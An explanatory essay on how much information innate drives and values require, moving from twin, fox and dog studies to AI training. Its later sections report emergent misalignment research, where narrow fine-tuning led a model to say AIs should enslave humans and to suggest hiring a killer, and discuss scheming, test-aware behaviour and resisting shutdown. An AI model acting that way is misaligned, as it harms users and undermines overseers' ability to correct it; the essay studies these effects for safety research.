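Twins raised apart largely avoid a frequent objection to twin studies, that people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* cites a heritability of 56% for conservatism among twins raised apart. Separated families are also useful because culture that parents pass on can look just like genetic inheritance in data from intact families, as *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains. According to Discover, adopted children are likely to follow their adoptive parents' political party but not necessarily their ideology.

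Genomic studies look for DNA differences directly. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026) covers up to 1.14 million people and five broad traits, including extraversion and neuroticism (the tendency to feel anxious and upset). Common genetic variants explained 4.8% to 9.3% of the variation in each trait, or up to 13.3% with questionnaires of typical reliability.

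Twin and family studies put the heritability of the same traits at about 40%. Rare variants, which this method misses, probably explain part of the gap, but the twin estimates could also be too high. The smaller figures are hard to dismiss because the genetic associations changed little when the researchers compared members of the same family.

### How much does the family matter?

Growing up in the same home has less effect on how alike people are than one might expect. *Missing compared to what?* describes a 2015 analysis of almost 18,000 traits of all kinds, in which genetic differences accounted for an average of 49% of the variation and the shared environment for 17%. In *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems*, Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024) studied 708 pairs of Norwegian twins aged 56 to 71. Of the six traits they measured, including trust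 and altruism, authoritarianism was the only one whose best-fitting model included an effect of the shared environment.

Using data from 1,440 German families, including parents and other siblings, Kandler and colleagues also concluded that parents pass on some of their authoritarianism by example or teaching as well as through genes. They found no clear sign of this for social dominance. Families and friends may matter more for changes in people's views than for stable differences between people. In *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes* (2024), only the shared environment explained how people's social ideology changed over time.

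A small family effect means only that the differences between the homes in a study had little influence. Most of these homes are in one country, with similar schools, laws and television, and a twin study can't detect the effect of anything they share. Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023) make this point about happiness in *Worldwide Well-Being*.

Suppose that some value has a variance of 100 units within each country, of which 40 are genetic and none come from the shared environment. If cultural differences between countries add 25 units, the worldwide variance is 125 units. Genes then account for 32% of it, and cultural differences between countries account for 20%.

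### Miller's objection

In 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller cited findings like these to argue against *shard theory*, Pope and Turner's account of how people acquire values. According to the theory, genes supply crude reward circuits, and learning from those rewards produces many separate wants, or shards, that become active in different situations. Miller called shard theory a relatively "Blank Slate" theory, meaning that it attributes nearly everything to experience.

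He argued that if everyone starts with the same few rewards, upbringing rather than genetic differences should predict who becomes religious or conservative. The influence of genes should also fade as experience accumulates, yet the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Genetic differences also affect wiring throughout the cortex, but shard theory treats that wiring as mostly random at the start.

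Byrnes, who developed the model of the brain that shard theory largely borrows, replied that he finds twin studies convincing and sees no conflict. People can inherit different reward functions, and they need time to find the way of life that suits theirs. He imagines a girl whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing. If a sheltered childhood keeps her from hearing such ideas, she will not be an authoritarian child. As an adult she will probably come across them and like them, so the influence of her genes will grow with age.

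He also pointed out that he likes a brand of chocolate, the Charles River, a neighbour called Dani and perhaps 5,000 other things, and that nobody thinks he has a gene for each. Genes that affect taste probably contribute to his liking for the chocolate, and genes that affect his sense of beauty to his liking for the river. A first kiss beside the river would have made him like it a little more. He accepts that genes determine the cortex's large-scale layout, but thinks the cortex still has to learn its contents.

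Pope's rough guess was that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. He and Turner meant shard theory to explain how genes influence values, and he thought it ruled out only extreme genetic determinism. Turner had earlier cited mathematical ability, which is heritable even though our ancestors were never selected for doing algebra. Inherited differences in how well certain brain areas learn could explain this.

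Miller's evidence counts against any theory in which everyone starts with identical rewards and learns in the same way. But it doesn't show that the innate part of values takes a lot of information to describe, because two people's rewards could differ in only a few settings.

The evidence on whether genetic influence grows with age is mixed. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* describes a study that found genetic influence on conservatism only after age 20, which fits the story about Alice. Kandler and colleagues expected genetic influence on their two traits to grow between ages 15 and 27, but found no clear increase. For authoritarianism, the influences that grew were those only twins share, such as having the same friends or arguing about politics with each other. Their samples at each age were too small to rule out a modest genetic increase.

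### Why heritability does not count bits

Nearly everyone is born with two feet because of their genes, yet the number of feet a person has is barely heritable. Most people with fewer than two feet have lost one through accident or illness, so genetic differences explain almost none of the variation. A commenter used this example against Miller, who answered that measurement errors often make heritability estimates too low. He was right, but even a perfect estimate would only describe differences between people.

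The same applies to drives. Suppose hunger takes 1,280 bits to specify, all 1,000 people in a village have the same DNA for it, and ten of them have lost their appetite through illness. The heritability of hunger in this village is zero, even though genes supply all 1,280 bits.

Suppose that a single genetic difference, worth one bit, sets how quickly children take to whatever the adults around them do. Each religious service adds 0.1 to the devotion score of half the children and 0.2 to that of the other half. If every child attends 100 services, the two groups score 10 and 20, and the heritability of devotion is 100%. But the DNA contains nothing about religion, and in a village that cared only about football, the same difference would have made love of football heritable.

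If half the children in each group attend 50 services and the other half attend 150, the scores are 5, 10, 15 and 30. Their variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 87.5. The difference between the two genetic groups accounts for 25 of this, so heritability falls to 29% even though no one's DNA has changed.

Some evidence suggests that genes may influence people's values indirectly, through temperament. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) scored each person by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants linked to neuroticism. The scores correlated with differences across the whole range of people's values, though the study could not establish the cause.

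PsyPost's *Genetic variations help explain the link between cognitive ability and liberalism* describes a similar result for politics. Siblings with higher genetic scores for intelligence and education tended to be more liberal, but the researchers don't know whether the genes acted through intelligence or in some other way.

Likewise, *People’s desire to be in nature and how they experience it* finds that a liking for nature is partly heritable, but notes that people could still have learned it, so the result can't settle whether Byrnes is right about an innate detector for pleasant landscapes.

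The number of variants that geneticists find is also a poor measure of innate information. The large personality study identified 1,260 variants. Recording which versions a person has would take at most about 1.5 bits per variant, or less than 240 bytes. That record would cover only part of what makes people's temperaments differ, and it would leave out all the DNA that gives everyone a temperament in the first place.

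### What people value everywhere

Twin studies can't detect drives that everyone has, so researchers have to look for those by comparing societies. In 2001, the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared how people in more than 50 countries ranked ten kinds of value. Care for friends and family, independence, and concern for people in general usually came near the top, while power, tradition and excitement came near the bottom.

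Most of those people were teachers or students, who may differ less from country to country than whole populations do. Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues (2019) searched anthropologists' records of 60 societies, many of them small and traditional, for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperation, including helping relatives, returning favours and respecting property. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable.

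Some social emotions also seem to work similarly everywhere. Daniel Sznycer and colleagues (2018) asked people in 15 small-scale societies about acts such as stealing or being lazy. Some rated how ashamed they would feel if they did these things, and others rated how much they would look down on someone who did. The two sets of ratings matched closely within each society. We would expect this if shame tracks other people's opinions, as in Marblestone's example of his worry about LeCun.

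But societies weigh the same concerns differently. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran it in 15 small-scale societies and found average offers ranging from about a quarter of the money, among the Machiguenga of Peru, to more than half, among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Offers were higher where people traded more in markets and depended more on working together.

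A value can appear everywhere without being innate. People in every society make fire, probably because it is useful and easy to copy. Loyalty and fairness could similarly come from experiences that nearly all children share.

Miller thinks calling this "learning" can be misleading. He says that lungs grow properly only with air, but that it would be odd to say they learn their structure from it. Genes can similarly leave out anything that a child's surroundings reliably supply. If so, a universal value could be an evolved adaptation and still take up very little space in the genome.

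Sexual aversion between siblings may be an example. The anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed in 1891 that people lose sexual interest in anyone they lived with as young children. This rule doesn't require detecting genetic relatedness, so it should also affect unrelated children who grow up together.

In Taiwan, some families used to adopt a small girl and raise her with the son she would later marry. Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who met as adults. Studies of unrelated children who grew up together on Israeli communal farms found very few marriages between them, although many said in later interviews that they had felt some attraction. Growing up together may therefore reduce sexual attraction, but less than Westermarck thought.

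Values can also change greatly within one lifetime. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to about 70% in 2021. This was even faster than the change in attitudes to slavery, and many people must have changed their minds.

Social attitudes can still be highly heritable throughout such a change. If every child in the imaginary village attended twice as many services, all the devotion scores would double and heritability would stay the same. High heritability is therefore a poor reason to think a value is fixed. Fast change also doesn't show that innate drives are weak, because the people who changed their minds may have had the same sympathy and sense of fairness all along and applied them differently once they knew openly gay friends or relatives.

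### Breeding tame foxes

Breeders can change what an animal wants through selection, and we can count how much selection it takes. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for friendliness to people. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, he started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms, and the breeders allowed only about 5% of males and 20% of females in each generation to reproduce.

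Keeping one male in 20 gives 4.3 bits of selection and keeping one female in five gives 2.3 bits, for an average of 3.3 bits per generation. *Human Social Evolution* instead says the breeders kept about the tamest 10%, which also gives 3.3 bits.

Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment, reported in 1999 how many pups belonged to the tamest class. Before they are a month old, these pups start to whimper for attention and lick people, much as dogs do.

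| Generation | Pups in the tamest class | Total selection |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The first few | 20 bits |
| 10 | 18% | 33 bits |
| 20 | 35% | 66 bits |
| About 35 | 70–80% | 116 bits |

The change was mostly genetic. When the researchers moved embryos between tame and aggressive mothers, the pups' behaviour resembled that of their genetic parents.

The last total in the table is less than 15 bytes, under a tenth of the 160 bytes allowed earlier for a simple drive. But it counts the breeders' choices by the old rule. With 300 breeding foxes, the newer ceiling of 2*NC* would be about 2,000 bits per generation, so the low total alone can't prove that the foxes gained no new drive.

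Other evidence suggests that breeding mainly adjusted drives the foxes already had. *Human Social Evolution* notes that a few of the original foxes were less aggressive and more curious about people than the rest. Friendliness increased quickly during the first ten generations, and *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* describes this as strong evidence that the useful genetic variants were already present. Selection only had to make them more common and combine them in the same animals.

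The foxes' stress system also changed. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes a comparison between ordinary Finnish farm foxes and foxes from a line selected for tameness for over 30 generations. The tame foxes had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood, before and after being caught, and were more willing to take food from a person's hand. Crosses between the two fell in between, which would make sense if many variants each had a small effect.

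The age at which fear begins may matter too. Trut reported that ordinary farm pups begin to fear unfamiliar things at about six weeks, while tame pups begin at about nine weeks or later. Such a delay takes only a few bits to specify, and it gives tame pups extra weeks to get used to people through experience.

Critics have pointed out that the foxes were not wild to begin with. *Human Social Evolution* says that farmers had been breeding them in captivity for about 50 years, and *Being a Dog* describes more than 50 generations of selection for docility on Canadian farms. Rejecting the wildest tenth of the animals in each of 50 generations would have added about 8 bits of selection, and rejecting the wildest half would have added 50. So turning a wild fox into a tame one took more bits of selection than the table shows, perhaps half again as many, but the total is still small.

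*Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* reports that the physical changes associated with tame animals, such as floppy ears, also appeared in foxes selected for aggression. This is a serious problem for Belyaev's theory that tameness causes those changes. It matters much less for estimating how many bits it takes to change a drive, because the foxes selected for tameness and those selected for aggression still ended up behaving in opposite ways.

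Under the old one-bit rule for the speed of selection, at least 37 bytes were available for changes in human drives. Even that minimum is enough for two adjustments as large as the one in the foxes, so our ancestors could have become much more sociable within that limit.

### What dog breeds add

Dogs have undergone longer and more varied selection. Evan MacLean and colleagues (2019) combined behavioural reports on more than 14,000 dogs with genetic data from 101 breeds. On average, genetic similarity between breeds accounted for about half of the variation in behaviour, and for more in traits such as trainability and chasing.

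Kathleen Morrill and colleagues (2022) studied individual dogs, including many mongrels, and found that breed explained only about 9% of the differences in behaviour. The two results are compatible because breeds can differ on average while the dogs within each breed vary a lot.

Even in specialised working dogs, breeding seems to have adjusted old drives rather than created new ones. When wolves hunt, they stare at their prey, stalk it, chase it, bite it and kill it. Border collies have a strong tendency to stare, stalk and chase, but usually a much weaker tendency to bite. Many collie pups will crouch and stare at ducks or children as readily as at sheep, and a shepherd has to teach them where the flock should go.

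## Does the comparison carry over to training an AI?

A working collie gets its behaviour in stages, first from a genome that breeders have adjusted and then from a shepherd's training. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, also gets its behaviour in stages. Developers write code that defines a neural network and a way of training it. In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in a very large amount of text, with its weights changing slightly after each batch. Developers then *fine-tune* it on smaller sets of examples. Many also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

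What the genome argument implies for such a system depends on which of these parts we match with the genome.

### What is an AI's genome?

One possible counterpart to the genome is the AI's trained weights, with training as the counterpart to evolution. Evolution and training both make many small changes to stored information and tend to keep the ones that improve a score. People who worry about AI have often used this comparison to argue that an AI trained for one purpose may end up pursuing another, just as evolution selected people for reproduction and they invented contraception.

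If this match is right, the bounds that earlier sections place on people hardly limit AIs. The weights of a large model take up over a thousand times as much space as the human genome, so the model's "innate" wants could be far more numerous and specific than any animal's.

Quintin Pope thinks this is the wrong match. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) describes evolution as an outer loop that adjusts a learning process, and each animal's lifetime as a complete run of that process. The genome then corresponds to the training code, and the weights correspond to the connections in an adult brain, which are lost when the animal dies.

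Pope estimates that a brain makes at least two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the genome once. He calculates that even if culture passes on only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times faster than the genome. This assumes that one round of selection is worth no more than one update. If an update is worth one bit and selection reaches the newer ceiling of 600 bits per generation, culture would still advance about 200 times faster, although real selection probably falls well short of that ceiling.

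Pope argues that ancient and modern people are like two separate training runs on different data, so modern people's use of contraception is weak evidence of how a single trained AI will behave in an unfamiliar situation. This seems right, but it only removes one reason to expect trouble. Pope himself says human learning is the better guide to AI mainly because evolution is such a poor one.

If the genome corresponds to the code, the bound applies to what developers write: the network's design, the reward and any written description of how the model should behave. All of this is short, but as with the genome, its length limits the model's final values only if experience adds little to them, and the training text adds a great deal. Pope similarly expects that swapping one standard training algorithm for another would hardly affect how nice a model is. He calls choices of architecture "values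 neutral", unlike choices of data.

A third possibility is that pretraining falls somewhere between evolution and learning within a lifetime. Dwarkesh Patel asked Adam Marblestone how evolution could resemble pretraining when so little information passes through the genome. (Patel put the genome at 3 gigabytes, which is four times the storage bound because it counts a full byte for each letter.) Marblestone answered that evolution may have stored its results mostly in reward functions and innate behaviours, and put little into the starting connections of the part of the brain that learns.

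Pretraining does almost the reverse. It uses one simple objective and stores everything learned in the network's connections. The resulting network is trained on far more text than any adult has read, but it can continue a murderer's diary as readily as a saint's. This pretrained network is the prior for the fine-tuning that follows. It is huge, and a short instruction can have a large effect by referring to something already in it. This version of the comparison fits current practice best, and most of the evidence below concerns it.

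### How the sizes compare

The code for training a model can be very short. nanoGPT, a teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has about 600 lines, or 30 kilobytes, and can train a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The program relies on large software libraries, much as a genome relies on the egg. A leading company's code is far longer, but much of it keeps thousands of chips working together.

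Some companies also publish a description of the character they want their models to have. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has roughly 23,000 words, or about 140 kilobytes. A good compression program might reduce that to 40 kilobytes, which is within the range of 20 to 50 kilobytes estimated for innate drives from Steven Byrnes's guess about pseudocode.

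The resemblance is partly accidental. The constitution can use the word "honest" without explaining it because the model has already been trained on millions of texts that use it, but the genome has to build a brain that can represent anything like honesty.

The leading American companies don't disclose the sizes of their models, so the best figures come from models whose weights anyone can download. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up a terabyte, about 1,300 times the storage bound of the genome. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion *tokens*, the words and pieces of words into which text is split. At about four bytes per token, that is about 62 terabytes of text.

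As with DNA, a model's weights take up more space than the information they hold. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025, from experiments on much smaller models, that a language model can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, Kimi K2's trillion parameters could hold 450 gigabytes, which is too little to store its training text word for word. This bottleneck is mild compared with the genome's. The text is about 140 times the estimated capacity of the weights, whereas a list of the brain's connections is some 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

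| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| One pass-or-fail reward | at most 1 bit |
| Innate drives, from Byrnes's guess | 20–50 kilobytes |
| nanoGPT's code | 30 kilobytes |
| Claude's constitution | 140 kilobytes |
| Functional information in the human genome | 16–62 megabytes |
| Human genome, storage bound | 764 megabytes |
| Kimi K2's weights | 1 terabyte |
| Kimi K2's training text | 62 terabytes |

The first row is for reinforcement learning. If a model writes a program and a test either passes or fails it, the result carries at most one bit. It carries less when the outcome is predictable, falling to 0.47 bits if the model succeeds 90% of the time and 0.08 bits if it succeeds 99% of the time. A million attempts supply at most 125 kilobytes, less than the constitution. Pretraining supplies far more information. If each token contains about two bits that even a good model can't predict, 15.5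 trillion tokens supply nearly 4 terabytes, though a lot of that is noise.

The limit of one bit per reward is firmer than the limit of one bit per generation. But a single step of reinforcement learning may use thousands of graded attempts, each of which provides up to one bit, much as selection can bias the choice of every parent in a generation.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that rewards carry little information. In 2025 John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab used reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics problems, either changing all of a model's weights or training only a tiny add-on to them. Training only the add-on worked just as well, even at the smallest size they could make it.

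### Was a short specification enough for people?

On a hopeful reading of these sizes, a short specification plus human data may be enough to train an AI that cares about people. A genome with at most tens of megabytes of functional information, and perhaps only tens of kilobytes for drives, produces adults who mostly care about one another. The other information that shapes them comes from growing up among people. Developers can also write tens of kilobytes, and they have more human-made data than any child could take in. Pope is optimistic for related reasons. He thinks human values form by a fairly simple process, similar in its principles to the training of neural networks.

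A short specification can still be hard to find. There are 2^160,000 different files of 20 kilobytes, and evolution found ours by testing an immense number of animals. The hopeful inference is stronger if many different specifications would work. Human variation is some evidence that they would, since people differ in innate temperament and most still turn out decent. But these differences are small variations on a single design, so we can't infer from them how a very different design would turn out.

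The opposite inference is that people have something the data don't contain. When a small boy hits his friend and she cries, innate circuits of the kind Byrnes describes make her crying unpleasant for him. A language model that reads about the same event learns that crying often follows hitting, but the objective of predicting text doesn't make the crying bad for the model. It gets the same credit for predicting a cruel character's next remark as for predicting a kind one's. It could therefore learn to predict human values extremely well without sharing any of them.

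Marblestone suspects that AI researchers have neglected the brain's learning objectives. He told Patel that machine learning tends to use mathematically simple objectives, while evolution may have produced many different ones for different areas of the brain, which become active at different ages. He was trying to explain why people learn so much from so little data, but if he is right, the missing objectives would matter at least as much for what a learner comes to want.

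Fine-tuning supplies some of what prediction lacks, because it rewards certain answers over others. A pretrained model already represents human values in some form, so fine-tuning might only have to select them, and an instruction to do that could be very short.

A short instruction helps only if developers have a way to carry it out. Suppose a laboratory wants cells that grow well in a vat, and a computer file lists the 500 genetic variants those cells would need. A one-line command can retrieve the list, but the cells will not have the variants until somebody finds a way to insert them. For AI, the corresponding question is how reliably fine-tuning can make a model act on values it already represents, which researchers can test.

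### Are human values easy to infer because they are simple?

An AI that doesn't share people's rewards might still infer them by watching what people do. *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* argues that this is feasible only because evolution forced human motivation through a few narrow channels. It supports this with a calculation of how many examples of behaviour a learner would need.

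The calculation uses a theorem from Abbeel and Ng (2004), *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program watches an expert and infers what reward the expert is pursuing. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of *k* known features. For a driver, the features might include which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something, and the program has to find out how much each one matters. They prove that *m* demonstrations are enough if

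m ≥ [2k/(ε(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k/δ).

Here ε is how much worse than the expert the program may do, and δ is the chance that it does worse than that. The discount factor γ makes each step count slightly less than the one before, so that a γ of 0.99 corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead. The essay sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05, which gives these numbers of demonstrations:

| How far ahead the expert looks | 10 features | 1,000 features |
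|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| About 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

The essay concludes that learning complex values would take at least 20 billion samples, in which case "we are doomed", and that simple values would take about 200 times fewer (the exact ratio is 177). The arithmetic is correct, but the theorem doesn't support the conclusion.

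Abbeel and Ng's proof guarantees that 21 billion demonstrations are enough, but a learner could need far fewer.

The essay also misstates the tolerance when it describes an ε of 0.1 as 10%. Because ε applies to the total reward over time, which can reach 100 when γ is 0.99, an error of 0.1 is 0.1% of the maximum. Allowing a 10% error means setting ε to 10, which reduces the 21 billion to 2.1 million and the 120 million to about 12,000.

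The ratio of 177 is doubtful too. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire proved a similar result in which *k* appears only inside the logarithm. The weights on the features add up to one, so the error in the weighted sum can't exceed the largest error in any single feature, however many features there are. Going from 10 features to 1,000 then multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by about 1.8. After talking to Abbeel, Syed and Schapire believed the same reasoning covers the original method.

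In Abbeel and Ng's tests, a few demonstrations were usually enough. One test used a grid with 64 features, for which the formula gives a billion demonstrations at the essay's settings, but the program came close to the expert's performance after a handful. In another, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including hitting as many other cars as possible, and the program learned to imitate every style. The grid test does give the essay some support, since the program needed fewer demonstrations when it knew in advance which features carried any reward.

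A bigger difficulty is that Abbeel and Ng's method assumes the features are known from the start. Programmers can define a collision in a driving simulator. For human values, most of what we would want to learn is the list of features, such as dignity and friendship, and how to recognise each one. Even with the right features, Abbeel and Ng guarantee only that the program will perform about as well as the expert, and it may never recover the expert's actual reward.

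The number of dimensions is also a different quantity from description length. If a thousand features already exist and each needs a weight with 16 possible levels, the weights take 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes. A genome could easily store that. But a single feature could take megabytes to define. So the small size of the genome doesn't show that human values have few dimensions.

The essay proposes a way to test whether people's values have about ten dimensions. If they do, a program that predicts someone's answers to questions about values should improve little after roughly 150 comparisons. The essay also cites a study in which four components of a language model's internal activity were enough to reproduce nearly the whole effect of training it on human preferences. This result fits the claim, although it describes only what the training changed in one model.

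One commenter doubts that the genetic bottleneck limits how complex human values are, because any learning algorithm that works well has to favour simple solutions. People's values would then be fairly simple even if the genome were enormous. The commenter also objects that simple rewards don't keep learned values simple, which applies equally to an AI with a simple objective and complicated training data. On this view, human values are not especially simple, but they don't fill the brain.

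The essay's discussion concedes that the argument may not extend to AIs. People design them, and their motives have not passed through a narrow channel as ours did in evolution. If an AI has no such channel, its values may be harder to infer than a person's. If it has one, whatever it learns might carry over consistently to new situations and still be incompatible with what people want.

### How little it takes to change a model's conduct

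Another commenter on the essay cited *emergent misalignment* as evidence that values are low-dimensional. In experiments on emergent misalignment, training a model to do one bad thing made it behave badly in general.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. Its responses on topics unrelated to code also changed. It told a user who asked for its philosophical thoughts about AI that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who complained about her husband hire someone to kill him.

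On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned in this sense, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50%, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

Control models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. So the insecure code was not enough by itself to cause the change. Betley and colleagues suggest that the change depends on the intent the answers seem to reveal. Someone who secretly gives a beginner dangerous code is probably malicious, unlike someone who provides it for a lesson.

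The effect doesn't require code. The researchers also produced it by training on number sequences from a model told to be evil, which included many numbers like 666 and 911. In that experiment, the effect appeared mainly when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Other groups have produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips, with up to 40% of answers misaligned. It also appeared in a model that had only been through pretraining, so it doesn't depend on the later training that companies use to make models polite.

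Such a change can take little information. Six thousand short programs come to perhaps a few megabytes, most of it ordinary code, and the difference between the harmful data and the harmless control was a statement of purpose in each request. In 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues got the effect by training the smallest possible add-on to one layer of a model with 14 billion parameters. The add-on has about 19,000 numbers, or 38 kilobytes at two bytes each. That is less than a millionth of the size of GPT-scale training text, but it changed how the model answered questions on all sorts of subjects.

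Such a small addition could hardly contain a new set of evil values. It more likely strengthened something already present from pretraining, and several later studies support this. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of internal activity that grew stronger during the bad fine-tuning in four openly available models. The patterns related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the characters people ask a model to play to get it to break its rules.

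Strengthening just one of these patterns in a normal model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. Adjusting one in a misaligned model could return that model nearly to normal. A search of a million web pages for text that activated the patterns repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. This also suggests that the fine-tuning draws on something already present in the model.

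Researchers still disagree about how to describe this. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations in terms of a malicious personality and argues that the effect is ordinary generalisation from data. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, since a language model's personality is presumably just a pattern the model has generalised from text.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) poses a more serious challenge, because it reproduced the effect but found it much less robust than earlier work implied. The effect depended heavily on minor properties of the training data, and the paper found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of it. So the percentages above can't be assumed to hold generally. All of these studies still support the weaker claim that a small amount of fine-tuning can sometimes change a model's behavior broadly.

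This is surprising if, as Pope expected in his essay, training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations. Emergent misalignment fits that rule only if sabotaging a beginner's program and recommending a hired killer count as similar. Apparently they are similar for a model trained on human writing, in which the same sort of character might do both.

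This doesn't mean that goodness has a short description. A commenter on the bottleneck essay gives the example of an elephant. A language model probably has one direction in its internal activity, or very few, that stands for elephants. A single 16-bit number can record how strongly an elephant is present in what the model is processing, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it that number. The direction works because the rest of the network already contains the model's information about elephants. A direction for good and evil works in the same way.

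The person who had raised emergent misalignment accepted most of this and suggested another limit. An 8-gigabyte model, with 8 billion parameters at one byte each, represents good and bad reasonably well, along with many other subjects. A usable description of goodness therefore takes less than 8 gigabytes, and probably much less. But 8 gigabytes is about ten times the genome's storage bound, so this limit doesn't show whether the description would fit in a genome.

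Fine-tuning can evidently redirect values that a model already represents with very little information. This supports the hopeful inference, because training a model to behave well in many situations could, by the same mechanism, make it behave well in others. But the developers in these experiments also got a result that they would not have predicted from the data, which is what the opposite inference would lead us to fear.

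### Does a safe AI need human-like motives?

Both inferences depend on the assumption that an AI should end up with values like ours. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself on this subject, questions whether that is necessary.

Carlsmith criticizes an argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In his summary, current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high scores in training. Such an AI would most want a world with almost nothing in it that people value, and it would create that world if it were intelligent enough to take over.

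Carlsmith thinks the strange drives are plausible but not certain. Natural selection could not aim people directly at reproductive fitness because our ancestors had no such concept. An AI that learns from human text does have concepts of honesty and kindness, and its motives could form around them. He finds emergent misalignment oddly human, because the model seems to draw on a familiar kind of character. But some of the private reasoning that models produce in tests seems very alien to him. In one case, a model considering whether to cheat kept repeating meaningless phrases about illusions and marinade.

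Even if an AI's drives are strange, Carlsmith denies that disaster follows. The argument for disaster assumes that values are fragile, so that a small error in them ruins everything. That may be true of an all-powerful ruler that pursues its goals to the extreme, and he would not trust a human in that position either. But developers are mostly trying to build an AI that follows instructions safely and lets people correct it or shut it down. Such an AI could refuse an immoral order, as a conscientious objector does, without resisting retraining. He knows of no argument that this kind of safety is equally fragile.

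He compares such an AI to a program that sorts photographs. An attacker can alter a picture of a gorilla so that the program labels it a school bus, a mistake no person would make. The program doesn't see as we do, yet it handles most new photographs well. Likewise, an AI with alien motives might behave strangely in some situations but not in the ones that matter, and its strange behavior might not involve seizing power.

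If he is right, the description length of human values matters less than both sides have assumed. Developers would need to convey a much shorter list of things the AI must not do, although even "don't resist being shut down" depends on concepts the model has to learn first.

Carlsmith discusses two weak points in his case. The first is that an AI searching through a vast number of plans for the best one may find an extreme plan that obeys every rule on the list but defeats their purpose, even if the rules work well on ordinary plans. The second is *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during tests because it has worked out that they are tests. A photograph sorter has no reason to do that. Developers can study how a model generalises only if it isn't trying to mislead them, so he thinks they must first rule out scheming by a separate method.

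### What developers have that evolution did not

The most important difference for the genome argument is probably that AIs have no bottleneck. What a brain learns is lost unless it is passed on through culture, but developers can copy a terabyte of weights exactly. A trained model can therefore keep any amount of arbitrary detail, including habits that happened to score well in training and serve no other purpose. There is weak evidence from simulated cheetahs that a bottleneck tends to remove such quirks. If it does, AIs don't get that benefit.

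The training data are another difference. The first animals with social drives had no record of anybody's values to learn from, so evolution had to build those drives from crude cues such as a smile or a cry. A language model starts with billions of pages in which people praise, blame, advise and apologise. This is the best reason to think that an AI could need a shorter specification than a human. The same pages also contain all the villains that Vetter and colleagues found, and later fine-tuning can draw on both the villains and the values people express.

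Developers can also look inside a model, test it and retrain it. Pope points out that evolution has no way of intervening when a child is learning the wrong lesson, and Carlsmith notes that it involved almost no testing of how people would behave in new conditions. A company can test a model in thousands of invented situations before releasing it, and can reverse a change that turns out badly.

These tools are not always dependable. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt tried to remove the internal pattern behind a bad persona. When they blocked the pattern throughout a limited kind of fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model still learned the coding task. When they pushed a model away from the pattern while fine-tuning all of its weights, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 51%. They attribute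 the rise to the training compensating for the push and overshooting.

Retraining can also seem to work better than it does. *An Emergent Mirage* at first found that a few good examples realigned a misaligned model almost at once. But this effect depended largely on the good answers differing in length from the bad ones. Once the lengths matched, the researchers could repeatedly make the same model misaligned and then aligned again.

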